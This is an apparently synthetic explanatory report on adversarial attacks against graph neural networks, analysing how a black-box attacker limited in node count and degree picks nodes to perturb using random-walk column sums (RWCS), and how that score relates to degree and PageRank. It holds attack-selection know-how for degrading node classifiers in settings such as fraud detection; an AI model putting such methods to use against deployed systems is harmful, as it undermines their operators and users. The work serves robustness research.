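# How a black-box attacker chooses which nodes to perturb in a graph neural network when it can reach only some of them

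## What can the attacker see, and which nodes can it change?

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Each node usually carries a list of numbers, called its features, which might encode the words that occur in a paper. Node classification means assigning one of K classes to every node, such as a subject area to every paper, when the classes of only some nodes are known.

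A graph neural network (GNN) classifies each node by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours. This helps because linked nodes tend to be similar, but it also means that altering one node's data can change the class the model gives to other nodes, even if their own data is unchanged. Researchers have studied such attacks since about 2018, and most early ones assumed that the attacker knew the model's parameters, could query the model, or could freely choose what to alter. The attacker considered here sees the graph but not the model's parameters or predictions. Its main decision is which nodes to alter, and it may choose only a few, excluding the best-connected ones.

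### One layer of a graph neural network

Number the nodes from 1 to $N$ and let $X$ be the matrix whose row $i$ holds the features of node $i$. The neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains node $i$ itself and every node that shares an edge with it. Its size, $d_i$, is the degree of node $i$. (Textbooks often leave the node itself out of the count, so degrees here run one higher than the usual figure.) A GNN stacks $L$ layers, and Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, define layer $l$ by a rule that amounts to

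$$Z_i^{(l)} = W^{(l)} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \alpha_{ij} H_j^{(l-1)}, \qquad H_i^{(l)} = \max\left(0, Z_i^{(l)}\right)$$

The vector $H_j^{(l-1)}$ describes node $j$ after the previous layer, and the first layer starts from the raw features, $H^{(0)} = X$. Each layer adds up the neighbours' vectors, weighted by the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$, and multiplies the total by a weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ learned in training and shared by all nodes. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer omits ReLU and produces K numbers for each node, called logits, one per class. The model assigns each node the class with the largest logit.

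Suppose that $\alpha_{ij} = 1/d_i$, so that the layer takes an average, and that node $i$ has three neighbours besides itself, so its degree $d_i$ is 4. If an attacker adds a vector $\epsilon$ to the features of one of those neighbours, $Z_i^{(1)}$ in the first layer shifts by $W^{(1)}\epsilon/4$. Adding $\epsilon$ to two of them doubles the shift. Whether the predicted class changes depends on how far the correct logit was ahead. A second layer passes the shift on to the neighbours of $i$, and an $L$-layer model can carry it to any node within $L$ edges of the altered node.

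The experiments repeatedly use three designs. The graph convolutional network (GCN) sets the coefficients from node degrees alone, as $1/d_i$ or $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. The graph attention network (GAT) computes them from the nodes' vectors, so some neighbours count for more than others. The jumping knowledge network (JK-Net) keeps the output of every layer and combines them at the end, either by joining them into one long vector or by taking the largest value in each position.

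### Kinds of attack

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li et al., 2020) sorts attacks by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the data on which a trained model makes predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data before the model learns from it. Poisoning is usually harder to analyse, because each candidate change would produce a different trained model.

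The survey also separates attacks by goal. A targeted attack aims at a few chosen nodes, such as one fraudster's account in a credit-scoring system. The attacker may alter the target directly or alter other nodes that affect the target through the GNN. Jin and colleagues call the indirect version an influencer attack. An untargeted attack aims to make the model as inaccurate as possible across all the nodes it classifies. An attacker can modify features, add or delete edges, or inject new nodes and link them to existing ones.

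The attacker mounts an untargeted evasion attack on node features, leaving the edges and the model unchanged. Because it alters so few nodes, most of the errors it causes must occur at nodes it never altered.

### The problem with a node limit and a degree limit

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, set up the problem with social networks in mind. An attacker there typically controls a few bot accounts and would struggle to take over a celebrity's. They therefore put two limits on the attack set $S$, the nodes whose features the attacker changes. It may contain at most $r$ nodes, and no node in it may have a degree above $m$:

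$$\max_{S \subseteq V} \ \mathcal{L}(H, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S| \le r, \quad d_i \le m \ \text{ for all } i \in S, \quad H = f(\tau(X, S))$$

Here $V$ is the set of all nodes, $f$ is the trained GNN, $H$ holds its logits, and $y$ holds the true classes. The attack function $\tau$ adds the same perturbation vector $\epsilon$ to the features of every node in $S$ and leaves the other rows of $X$ unchanged. $\mathcal{L}$ is a classification loss, which grows as the model's logits move away from the true classes. The 2021 paper keeps the two limits but maximises the number of misclassified nodes instead, and the choice between these objectives matters a great deal.

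The attack has two steps. In the selection step, the attacker chooses $S$. In the perturbation step, it uses what it knows about the task to change the features of the chosen nodes. If a model predicts income, for example, age is a sensible feature to alter. Both papers study the first step and hold the second constant, so any difference in damage between two selection rules comes from the choice of nodes. Ma and colleagues (2021) note that a real attacker could tailor $\epsilon$ to each node if it knew enough about the nodes, and they treat the shared vector as the worst case for the attacker.

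In the experiments, $r$ is 1% of the nodes. The test graphs are three citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives their sizes as 2,708, 3,327 and 19,717 nodes, so the attacker may alter 27, 33 and 197 nodes respectively. The experiments set $m$ to the lowest degree among either the best-connected 10% of nodes or the best-connected 30%. The 30% setting is stricter because it puts a lower cap on degree. Since the condition is $d_i \le m$, the attacker can still choose nodes whose degree equals the cap, including some in the top group.

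Even at this scale, the attacker cannot try every option. With the 10% cap on Cora, it has at least 2,437 nodes to choose from, and there are more than $10^{63}$ ways to pick 27 of them. It also cannot compare the options, because evaluating $\mathcal{L}(H, y)$ requires the model's logits and the true classes, and it has neither. It therefore has to choose nodes using the graph.

### What "black-box" allows

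A white-box attacker knows everything about the model. The graph literature uses "black-box" for attackers with very different resources, though the word suggests an attacker who knows nothing about the model. Jin and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who lacks the model's parameters and the training labels but can query the model for scores or classes. This follows older usage in machine learning. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker knows nothing about the model except its outputs.

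Dai and colleagues divide this access into finer levels. Their attack, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries edge changes, checks whether the target model makes a mistake, and learns which changes work. In their "practical black-box" settings, the attacker receives either a confidence score or only the predicted class. In the "restrict black-box" setting, it may query the model about some samples and must then attack others without querying it.

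*A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same labels for different things. It calls an attacker who sees predictions but no parameters "practical white-box", and its "restrict black-box" attacker sees no predictions at all. Readers who compare results by the name of the setting will therefore be comparing attackers with quite different powers.

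| Attack | What the attacker may use besides the edges | What it changes | Which parts of the graph it may touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-S2V, practical black-box | The model's confidence scores, or only its predicted classes | Edges | In the node tests, one edge within two steps of the target |
| RL-S2V, restrict black-box | Answers to queries about other samples | Edges | The same |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | Details of the embedding method; known classes in the version that targets a node's class | Edges | Any node; in one test, all but a random share |
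| GF-Attack (Chang and colleagues) | Node features and the type of model | Edges | Any node, up to a limit on the number of changes |
| Ma and colleagues, 2020 and 2021 | The rough type of model and domain knowledge about features | Features | At most $r$ nodes of degree at most $m$ |

Dai and colleagues' tests on Cora give some idea of how much queries help an attacker. With one edge deletion per target, an exhaustive search over all permitted deletions lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 70.7%, the most any attacker could achieve under that limit. RL-S2V, reading only predicted classes, lowered it to 71.2%. On a second set of nodes, where RL-S2V had to apply what it had learned without further queries, it lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%. On that set, exhaustive search would have lowered accuracy to 70.8%, and deleting permitted edges at random lowered it to 78.4%. Without further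 queries, RL-S2V therefore missed nearly half of the achievable reduction, even though it had trained on the model it was attacking. An attacker that has never queried the model has even less information.

The literature describes the two middle entries in the table inconsistently. Ma and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the only earlier untargeted attacks that did not need predictions were those of Chang and colleagues and of Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*. According to Ma and colleagues, both attacks need access to node embeddings, which are vectors that a method learns to summarise each node's place in the graph. The setting that Ma and colleagues study does not allow this access.

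The two papers do not really support this description. Both write the attacker's objective in terms of an embedding matrix, which may be where the description comes from, but both then avoid the need to know that matrix. Bojchevski and Günnemann attack DeepWalk, a method that learns embeddings from random walks. They show that the loss of its best possible embedding can be computed from the singular values of a matrix built from the edges, so the attacker never has to learn the embedding or obtain it from the victim. When they target particular nodes, they use stand-in embeddings, also computed from the edges. They do assume full knowledge of the data and the model, in order to study the worst case. Chang and colleagues' method, GF-Attack, scores an edge change by its effect on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph filter, the part of the model that mixes neighbours' data, combined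 with the node features. It uses no labels, predictions or parameters. The original version needs the number of layers for its score; *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (2021), an extended version, dropped any assumption about that number.

The attacker in GF-Attack has roughly the same information as the attacker in Ma and colleagues' paper. But Ma and colleagues also limit which nodes the attacker can perturb, and their attacker changes features, not edges. Their claim to study the most restricted setting depends on the limit on nodes, and it is convincing only to the extent that this limit resembles the access a real attacker would have.

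### "No-box" attacks

Researchers who study image classifiers call an attack without queries "no-box". An earlier paper coined the term without developing an attack, and Li, Guo and Chen (2020) took it up in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*. Their attacker has no access to the model or its training set and makes no queries. It has only tens of images from the same domain, and it trains its own small model on them. The attack cut the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service from 100% to 15.4%. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the number of images must be small because an attacker with as many samples as the victim could train a similar model, and withholding the training data would then be pointless.

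Ma and colleagues mention in a footnote that their setting resembles this one. Neither attacker can inspect or query the model, but the two differ in what data they see. In the usual form of node classification, the model trains on a single graph that already includes the test nodes, with only their classes hidden. An attacker who sees that graph therefore sees the structure the model was trained on, though not the labels. The closer match is the version of "NoBox" in *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), where the attacker cannot query the victim model but knows what family of models it belongs to and has the dataset to be corrupted. To avoid the ambiguity, this report uses "strict black-box" for an attack made without the model's parameters, predictions or internal representations, whatever the attacker knows about the graph.

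### How realistic is the access?

The degree limit is meant to capture the difference between a celebrity's account and an ordinary one. It is a sensible first approximation, since famous accounts have many followers and are probably better guarded. But access depends on things that degree doesn't measure, such as a reused password or an employee who can be bribed. An attacker may be able to take over a popular shop's account but not the account of a security engineer with few followers. The limit has no direct meaning in the citation networks used in the experiments, because the nodes are published papers and much-cited papers are not guarded more closely than others.

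The limit also plays a smaller part in the theory than one might expect. In the reviews of the 2020 paper that NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference, made public, one reviewer remarked that $m$ does not seem to appear in the analysis and asked what role it has there. In the selection rules it works as a filter: the attacker strikes out every node above the cap and ranks those that are left. (The same reviewer thought the attack "not truly black-box" because the experiments used gradient information to build $\epsilon$, which is a complaint about the perturbation step.)

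A second assumption is that the attacker sees every edge. Ma and colleagues say that the graph structure is usually exposed to attackers. This is clearly true for citation networks, and nearly true for a social network with public follower lists if the attacker is willing to collect them. It is much less plausible for some other graphs. Dai and colleagues' largest test graph records one day of transactions on an e-commerce site. It has 2.4 million nodes, which represent buyers, sellers and credit cards, and 8.1 million edges. The company that runs the site has that graph, but a fraudster would know little beyond their own transactions. This matters because financial fraud is one of the standard motivations for this research.

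The assumption most generous to the attacker, though, is that it may pick any node under the cap. The 2020 paper describes an attacker who has access to only a subset of the nodes, but that subset is about nine tenths of the graph with the 10% setting and about seven tenths with the 30% setting. A person with a few bot accounts could reach far fewer nodes. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper doesn't discuss how the set of reachable nodes comes about, what properties it has, or how it affects the method. The 2021 paper kept the same two limits, so the objection applies to it as well.

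If the attacker holds a fixed set of accounts, $A$, the condition $i \in A$ replaces $d_i \le m$. If $A$ has no more than $r$ members, ranking the nodes doesn't help, because the attacker alters every account it holds. This assumes, as the 2020 analysis does, that altering one more node never repairs an error. If $A$ has more than $r$ members, the attacker still has to choose, but from much worse candidates than if it could reach every node. For example, an attacker holding 100 accounts scattered at random over a network of Cora's size would hold, on average, only about one of the 27 nodes it would have picked with free choice.

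The accounts a real attacker controls are unlikely to be a random sample, either. Bots registered by one person may be linked mainly to each other and to the few users who accept requests from strangers, so altering them would mostly affect other bots. Accounts taken over with leaked passwords would be more spread out and have real friends. Two attackers with the same number of accounts and the same degrees could therefore do very different amounts of damage, and no value of $m$ distinguishes them.

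Two years earlier, Bojchevski and Günnemann had tested something closer to an attacker who controls a fixed set of nodes. They observed that real attackers can act only through nodes under their control, so they marked a random 10%, 25% or 50% of nodes as restricted and discarded every edge change that involved one of them. The damage shrank as the restricted share grew, but even at 50% the attack still degraded the embeddings and did better than the simpler rules they compared it with. At that level only about a quarter of all node pairs remain available, since both ends of an edge must be unrestricted. This test is stricter than a cap on degree in that it removes nodes regardless of how well connected they are. It still leaves the attacker half of the nodes, far more than someone with a few bots would control.

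The degree-capped problem best fits an attacker who has not yet acquired any accounts and is deciding which to target by phishing or bribery, with enough resources for $r$ of them and knowing that the most prominent ones are out of reach. The ranking helps this attacker choose targets before the attack begins, although a complete model would also account for failed attempts and for some accounts requiring more resources than others. An attacker who prefers to register new accounts must instead decide where to attach them. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) reports an argument that such forged accounts are a more realistic threat than changes to existing edges.

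## How does the graph alone show which nodes influence a model's predictions?

The effect of one node's features on another node's output depends on the weight matrices and the mixing coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$. The attacker cannot see the weights, but in a GCN it can calculate the coefficients from the graph. Under some simplifying assumptions, the shared weights scale every node's influence by the same unknown factor, so the attacker can rank the nodes by influence without knowing it.

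### Influence follows a random walk

A random walk starts at a node and moves at each step to a random member of the current node's neighbourhood. Since $\mathcal{N}_i$ includes node $i$ itself, the walk sometimes stays where it is. The transition matrix $M$ holds the chance of each step:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/d_i & \text{if } j \in \mathcal{N}_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Multiplying $L$ copies of $M$ together gives $M^L$, whose entry $[M^L]_{ij}$ is the chance that a walk from $i$ is at $j$ after $L$ steps. Lovász (1993) sets out this standard result in *Random Walks on Graphs*.

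The same matrix describes a GCN that averages over neighbourhoods, with $\alpha_{ij} = 1/d_i$. With one layer, the output of node $j$ is $H_j = W^{(1)} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_j} X_i / d_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i} = M_{ji} W^{(1)}$$

This derivative, called the Jacobian, is a table with one row per class and one column per feature. Each entry is the rate at which one logit of node $j$ changes with one feature of node $i$.

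A second layer brings in ReLU, whose derivative is 1 where a hidden unit is active (its input is positive) and 0 where it is not. If the diagonal matrix $D_u$ holds these ones and zeros for node $u$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i} = \sum_{u} M_{ju} M_{ui} \, W^{(2)} D_u W^{(1)}$$

Each term corresponds to one path from $i$ through $u$ to $j$. The attacker can calculate $M_{ju} M_{ui}$ but doesn't know $D_u$, which depends on the trained weights and on the features around $u$.

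Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, the paper that introduced JK-Net, got round this by treating each ReLU as a random switch with the same probability of being active everywhere. Call that probability $\gamma$. On average $D_u$ is then $\gamma$ times the identity matrix, whichever node $u$ is, and it comes out of the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\right] = \gamma \, W^{(2)} W^{(1)} \sum_u M_{ju} M_{ui} = \gamma \, W^{(2)} W^{(1)} [M^2]_{ji}$$

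The same steps work for any number of layers. Summing over all paths of length $L$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\right] = \rho \, [M^L]_{ji} \, W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that every ReLU along a path is active. Only $[M^L]_{ji}$ depends on the pair of nodes. The order of its indices matters: the walk starts at $j$, whose output changes, and ends at $i$, whose features the attacker alters.

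In 2021, Ma and colleagues restated the assumption as each ReLU being active independently with probability $\gamma$, so that a path is active with probability $\rho = \gamma^L$. Their last layer has no ReLU, so the exponent should be $L - 1$, but this doesn't change the ranking because $\rho$ is the same for every pair. It is enough for every path to have the same chance of being active. Both of Ma and colleagues' papers also assume that the paths are independent of one another, but this is unnecessary because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated.

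The result needs no such assumption for a model without ReLU. *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) shows that in a linear GNN the Jacobian is exactly an entry of a power of the mixing matrix times the product of the weights, and that the weights cancel when comparing the influence of different nodes. Its mixing matrix adds up neighbours instead of averaging them, but the algebra is the same.

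With ReLU, the Jacobian still has an upper bound even without an assumption about the switches. $D_u$ keeps or zeroes each entry of a vector, so it cannot make the vector longer, and the size of the Jacobian is at most $[M^L]_{ji}$ times the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. *How does over-squashing affect the power of GNNs?* (2023) proves a similar bound for a broad class of models, again with the weights and the graph in separate factors. If $[M^L]_{ji}$ is tiny, node $i$ can have little effect on node $j$, whatever the switch values are, but a large entry does not guarantee a large effect. An attacker can therefore use the graph alone to rule nodes out, but needs the assumption about the switches to conclude that the top-ranked nodes have the most influence.

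### From influence to damage

Because the attack is untargeted, the attacker needs a single number for each node. Proposition 1 of Ma and colleagues' 2020 paper provides one for an averaging GCN. It uses the Carlini-Wagner loss, which for node $j$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_j = \max_k H_{jk} - H_{jy_j}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_j$ is zero when the model classifies node $j$ correctly. Otherwise it is the amount by which the largest logit exceeds the logit of the true class. The total loss is the sum of $\mathcal{L}_j$ over all nodes.

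The proof begins with a first-order expansion, which replaces the loss by a straight-line approximation around the unaltered features. Adding $\epsilon$ to the features of node $i$ then changes the total loss by roughly

$$\tilde{\Delta}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} (a^j)^T \, \frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i} \, \epsilon, \qquad a^j = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_j}{\partial H_j}$$

The vector $a^j$ has one entry per class. If the model misclassifies node $j$, the entry is 1 for the predicted class, $-1$ for the true class and 0 for the rest. If the model classifies node $j$ correctly, every entry is 0.

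Without the true classes and the predictions, the attacker cannot calculate $a^j$. Ma and colleagues assume that every node has the same probability $q_k$ of belonging to class $k$. They also assume that a node of class $l$ receives the prediction $k$ with a probability $p(k \mid l)$ that is the same across the graph. The expected value of $a^j$ is then the same vector $c$ for every node. Replacing the Jacobian with its random-walk average gives the proposition:

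$$\delta_i = \mathbb{E}[\tilde{\Delta}_i] = C \sum_{j=1}^{N} [M^L]_{ji}, \qquad C = \rho \, c^T W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)} \epsilon$$

(The paper's statement mistakenly sums over $i$ instead of $j$, the index used in the proof.) Since $C$ does not depend on $i$, the ratio of two nodes' expected effects equals the ratio of their column sums in $M^L$, which the attacker can calculate.

One step of the proof averages $a^j$ and the Jacobian separately and multiplies the results, which is valid only if the two are uncorrelated, and the stated assumptions don't guarantee this. Both quantities depend on which hidden units are active around node $j$, so in a real model they will usually be correlated to some extent.

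### What the constant hides

The constant $C$ contains everything that the attacker doesn't know about the model, and the ranking is useful only if $C$ is positive and not too small. Ma and colleagues' expression for the vector $c$ simplifies to

$$c_k = \sum_{l=1}^{K} p(k \mid l) \, q_l - q_k$$

The quantity $c_k$ is the share of nodes that the model assigns to class $k$ minus the share that truly belong to it. If the model assigns 30% of papers to a subject that accounts for 25% of them, $c_k$ is 0.05. A model can make many errors and still have $c = 0$, as long as the errors balance. For example, with two classes of equal size and a 10% error rate in each, the predicted shares match the true ones. Under the proposition, the expected change in loss is then zero to first order, whichever node the attacker picks. Cross-entropy, the loss that Ma and colleagues measured in their experiments,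 behaves similarly, except that the average predicted probability of a class replaces its share of predictions.

Under this loss, $a^j$ is zero wherever the model is right, so correctly classified nodes add nothing to $\delta_i$, even those close to changing class. To first order, the proposition therefore measures how much an attack worsens predictions that were already wrong. This suggests that ranking nodes this way may raise the loss without producing many new errors, as happened in the experiments.

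The sign of $C$ depends on $\epsilon$ and can't be determined from the graph. If $C$ is negative, altering the top-ranked nodes lowers the loss more than altering any others, and the attacker should have used $-\epsilon$. In the 2020 experiments, Ma and colleagues set the direction of each feature change from the gradient of the loss summed over all nodes, which makes the total of the nodes' first-order effects positive. By the proposition, that total is $NC$, because each of the $N$ rows of $M^L$ sums to 1, so $C$ is positive too. A real attacker would have to get the sign from domain knowledge.

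### Ranking nodes by column sums

In a first-order expansion, the effect of altering several nodes is the sum of their separate effects. The best attack set then consists of the $r$ nodes with the largest column sums among those that satisfy $d_i \le m$. Ma and colleagues call this rule Random Walk Column Sum, or RWCS, and its score is

$$I_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} [M^L]_{ji}$$

If one walker starts on every node and each takes $L$ random steps, the score $I_i$ is the expected number of walkers that end at node $i$. The scores total $N$, so their average is 1.

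The calculation takes little compute. The attacker gives every node a score of 1, then repeats one step $L$ times, in which each node divides its current score equally among its neighbourhood. For Pubmed, with its 44,324 edges, $M$ has 108,365 non-zero entries (two per edge and one per node), and four rounds take fewer than half a million multiplications. The attacker may not know how many layers the model has, so it also has to choose $L$, but in tests the choice made little difference.

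A small graph shows how the scores behave. It has 12 nodes in two separate pieces. In one piece, $a_1$ and $a_2$ each share an edge with all six of the nodes $x_1$ to $x_6$. In the other, $b$ shares an edge with each of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. With $L = 1$, the score of a node is the sum of $1/d_j$ over its neighbourhood:

- $a_1$ and $a_2$ have degree 7. Each scores $1/7 + 6 \times 1/3 = 2.14$.
- $b$ has degree 4 and scores $1/4 + 3 \times 1/2 = 1.75$.
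- Each $y$ has degree 2 and scores $1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75$.
- Each $x$ has degree 3 and scores $1/3 + 2 \times 1/7 = 0.62$.

The total is 12, as expected. The table also gives the scores for longer walks and for PageRank, a related measure of how central a node is.

| Node | Degree | RWCS, $L = 1$ | RWCS, $L = 2$ | RWCS, very large $L$ | PageRank × 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$, $a_2$ | 7 | 2.14 | 1.54 | 1.75 | 1.67 |
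| $b$ | 4 | 1.75 | 1.56 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| each $y$ | 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| each $x$ | 3 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

### How the score relates to degree

The $y$ nodes outrank the $x$ nodes at $L = 1$ although they have fewer neighbours. A property of random walks called reversibility explains why. If $i$ and $j$ share an edge, then $d_i M_{ij}$ and $d_j M_{ji}$ both equal 1, and otherwise both are 0. Applying this at every step of a path gives

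$$d_i [M^L]_{ij} = d_j [M^L]_{ji}$$

Solving for $[M^L]_{ji}$ and summing over $j$ turns the column sum into

$$I_i = d_i \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{[M^L]_{ij}}{d_j}$$

The score of node $i$ is its degree multiplied by the average of $1/d_j$, where $j$ is the node at which an $L$-step random walk from $i$ ends and $d_j$ is that node's degree. A node scores highly if it has many neighbours and the nodes around it have few. This fits how averaging works, since a node depends more on each entry in its average when there are fewer of them.

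The degree limit removes the nodes with the largest $d_i$ and leaves candidates with more similar degrees, so the second factor matters more. In the 12-node graph, a limit of $m = 3$ excludes $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b$. An attacker who ranks by degree would then choose an $x$, while one who uses RWCS with $L = 1$ would choose a $y$.

Longer walks weaken this distinction. On a connected graph, the chance of being at a node after many steps no longer depends on where the walk began and becomes proportional to the node's degree. Lovász gives this result for graphs that are not bipartite, meaning that their nodes do not split into two groups with edges only between the groups. Here the condition always holds, because a walk can stay where it is. As $L$ grows, $[M^L]_{ji}$ therefore tends to $d_i / \sum_k d_k$, and

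$$I_i \to \frac{N d_i}{\sum_{k} d_k} = \frac{d_i}{\bar{d}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average degree. In the limit, RWCS and degree produce the same ranking.

This is true only within a connected piece. The average degree is 4 in the piece with the $a$ and $x$ nodes and 2.5 in the piece with $b$, so even for very large $L$ each $y$ scores $2/2.5 = 0.80$ and each $x$ scores $3/4 = 0.75$. Scores also don't always approach their limits smoothly. For example, $b$ narrowly overtakes $a_1$ and $a_2$ at $L = 2$ but falls behind again at $L = 3$.

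How soon the limit matters depends on where in the graph the walk starts. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a social network from Google Plus. A walk that starts in the network's dense core reaches almost all of the graph within a few steps, while one that starts in a sparse, tree-like part covers only a small fraction of the nodes until it enters the core after about five steps and spreads quickly. So for a model with a few layers, RWCS may be close to a degree ranking in the core but still depend on local structure in the sparse parts.

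### How the score relates to PageRank

PageRank also scores a node by how often a random walk visits it, but the walk occasionally restarts at a random node. In the form that Ma and colleagues used as a comparison in 2021, the scores satisfy

$$PR(i) = \frac{1 - \beta}{N} + \beta \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \frac{PR(j)}{d_j}$$

with $\beta = 0.85$, so that the walk restarts with probability 0.15 at each step. Substituting the equation into itself over and over gives

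$$N \cdot PR(i) = (1 - \beta) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t \, I_i^{(t)}$$

where $I_i^{(t)}$ is the RWCS score for walks of $t$ steps. PageRank is therefore a weighted average of RWCS scores over all walk lengths. It gives 15% of the weight to walks of no steps, for which every node scores 1, about 8% to walks of four steps and 44% to longer ones. A NeurIPS reviewer of Ma and colleagues' 2020 paper thought the two rankings seemed quite similar and asked what RWCS added. The formula bears the reviewer out. What the paper did add is the derivation, which gives a reason why a score of this kind should predict an increase in loss.

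Since PageRank is an average of RWCS scores, results about PageRank on undirected graphs help explain RWCS. As the restart probability approaches zero, the average shifts towards long walks, and *Spectral centrality measures in complex networks* (2008) finds that PageRank then matches the degree distribution. With the usual restart probability, the match is only approximate. *PageRank in Undirected Random Graphs* (Avrachenkov, Kadavankandy and colleagues, 2017) shows that on large random graphs in which walks spread quickly, PageRank approaches a mixture of the degree distribution and the distribution from which the walk restarts. According to *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs* (2012), ordinary PageRank is exactly proportional to degree only if all nodes have the same degree.

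*Power-law hypothesis for PageRank on undirected graphs* (2024) proves that a node's PageRank, scaled by the size of the graph, never exceeds its degree. The same bound follows for RWCS from the identity above, because an average of $1/d_j$ is at most 1. A node with few neighbours can score higher than one with somewhat more, as the $y$ nodes do, but it cannot score very high, whatever the surrounding graph looks like. Limiting a node's degree therefore also limits its influence, at least for averaging models.

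### The normalisation that most GCNs use

The derivation so far is for $\alpha_{ij} = 1/d_i$. The original GCN, and most of those in use, set $\alpha_{ij} = 1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ instead. The survey *Over-Squashing in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) writes the resulting mixing matrix as $D^{-1/2}(A + I)D^{-1/2}$, where $A$ marks the edges, $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ now holds the degrees. Call this matrix $S$. Along any path the square roots of the intermediate degrees combine, and only those at the two ends are left over:

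$$[S^L]_{ji} = \sqrt{\frac{d_j}{d_i}} \, [M^L]_{ji}$$

Using reversibility again, the column sum becomes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} [S^L]_{ji} = \sqrt{d_i} \, \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{[M^L]_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_j}}$$

The scores now depend on the square root of degree, both for the altered node and for the nodes around it. On a connected graph, the ranking still approaches the degree ranking as $L$ grows, but the scores differ less between nodes. In the 12-node graph with $L = 1$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ score 1.45 each, $b$ scores 1.31, each $y$ scores 0.85 and each $x$ scores 0.77. The order is the same as before, but the $a$ nodes now score 1.9 times as much as the $x$ nodes instead of 3.5 times.

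Xu and colleagues say the two versions are nearly equivalent, especially when the nodes at the two ends of a path have similar degrees. But the pairs that matter most to an attacker often have very different degrees, because a good node to alter has many neighbours that have few neighbours themselves. For example, node $x_1$ gives $a_1$ a weight of 0.33 under averaging but 0.22 under the symmetric rule. RWCS therefore overstates how much damage a well-connected node can do to a standard GCN, even when it ranks the nodes correctly.

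### How far the assumptions hold

Equal activation probabilities are a simplifying assumption. In a trained network, some hidden units are active for almost every node and others only for nodes of a particular class, so $D_u$ varies across the graph. Another NeurIPS reviewer thought this assumption might limit how well the theory applies in practice. The theory also averages over hypothetical versions of the model in which units activate at random, while the attacker faces one model whose weights and inputs already determine which units are active.

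Xu and colleagues checked their result by comparing heat maps of the influence on a chosen node in trained GCNs with the random-walk probabilities from the same node. The two looked alike. For GCNs with residual connections, which add a node's previous vector back in at each layer, a "lazy" walk that stays at its current node more often matched better. These comparisons were made by eye on selected nodes. They make it plausible that influence spreads roughly as a random walk does, but they do not show how often the walk ranks two given nodes correctly.

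Some evidence also supports the first-order approximation. When Ma and colleagues attacked a GCN on Citeseer with nodes chosen by RWCS, the loss rose almost in proportion to the size of the perturbation. RWCS also raised the loss much more than choosing nodes by degree or by betweenness, which counts how many shortest paths run through a node, so the column sums were a good guide to the loss for that model and dataset.

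The assumption about labels is harder to accept. It can be defended as a description of the attacker's ignorance: someone who has seen no labels has no reason to expect a different class at one node than at another. Correlation between neighbours' labels does no harm to the expected value, for the same reason that correlated paths do not. But the attack takes place on one graph, in which similar nodes really do cluster together. If the expected value of $a^j$ differs between nodes, the proposition becomes

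$$\delta_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} C_j \, [M^L]_{ji}$$

with a separate constant for each affected node. Some of these constants can be negative. Suppose that $\epsilon$ adds words typical of biology papers. This may spoil predictions for physics papers, but it will tend to correct mistakes about biology papers that the model had placed in another subject. A node in the middle of the biology literature could have the highest column sum in the graph and still be a poor choice. RWCS has no means of detecting this, although an attacker who can tell roughly which region covers which subject could allow for it.

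JK-Net departs less from the theory. Xu and colleagues show that when JK-Net takes the largest value of each feature across layers, the expected influence on a node is a mixture of random walks of different lengths, and the mixture differs from node to node. In a trained six-layer JK-Net, they found that a node attached to a hub received most of its influence from its own features. A six-layer GCN would give those features little weight, because a six-step walk is unlikely to end where it began. RWCS with a single walk length may therefore overrate hubs when used against JK-Net.

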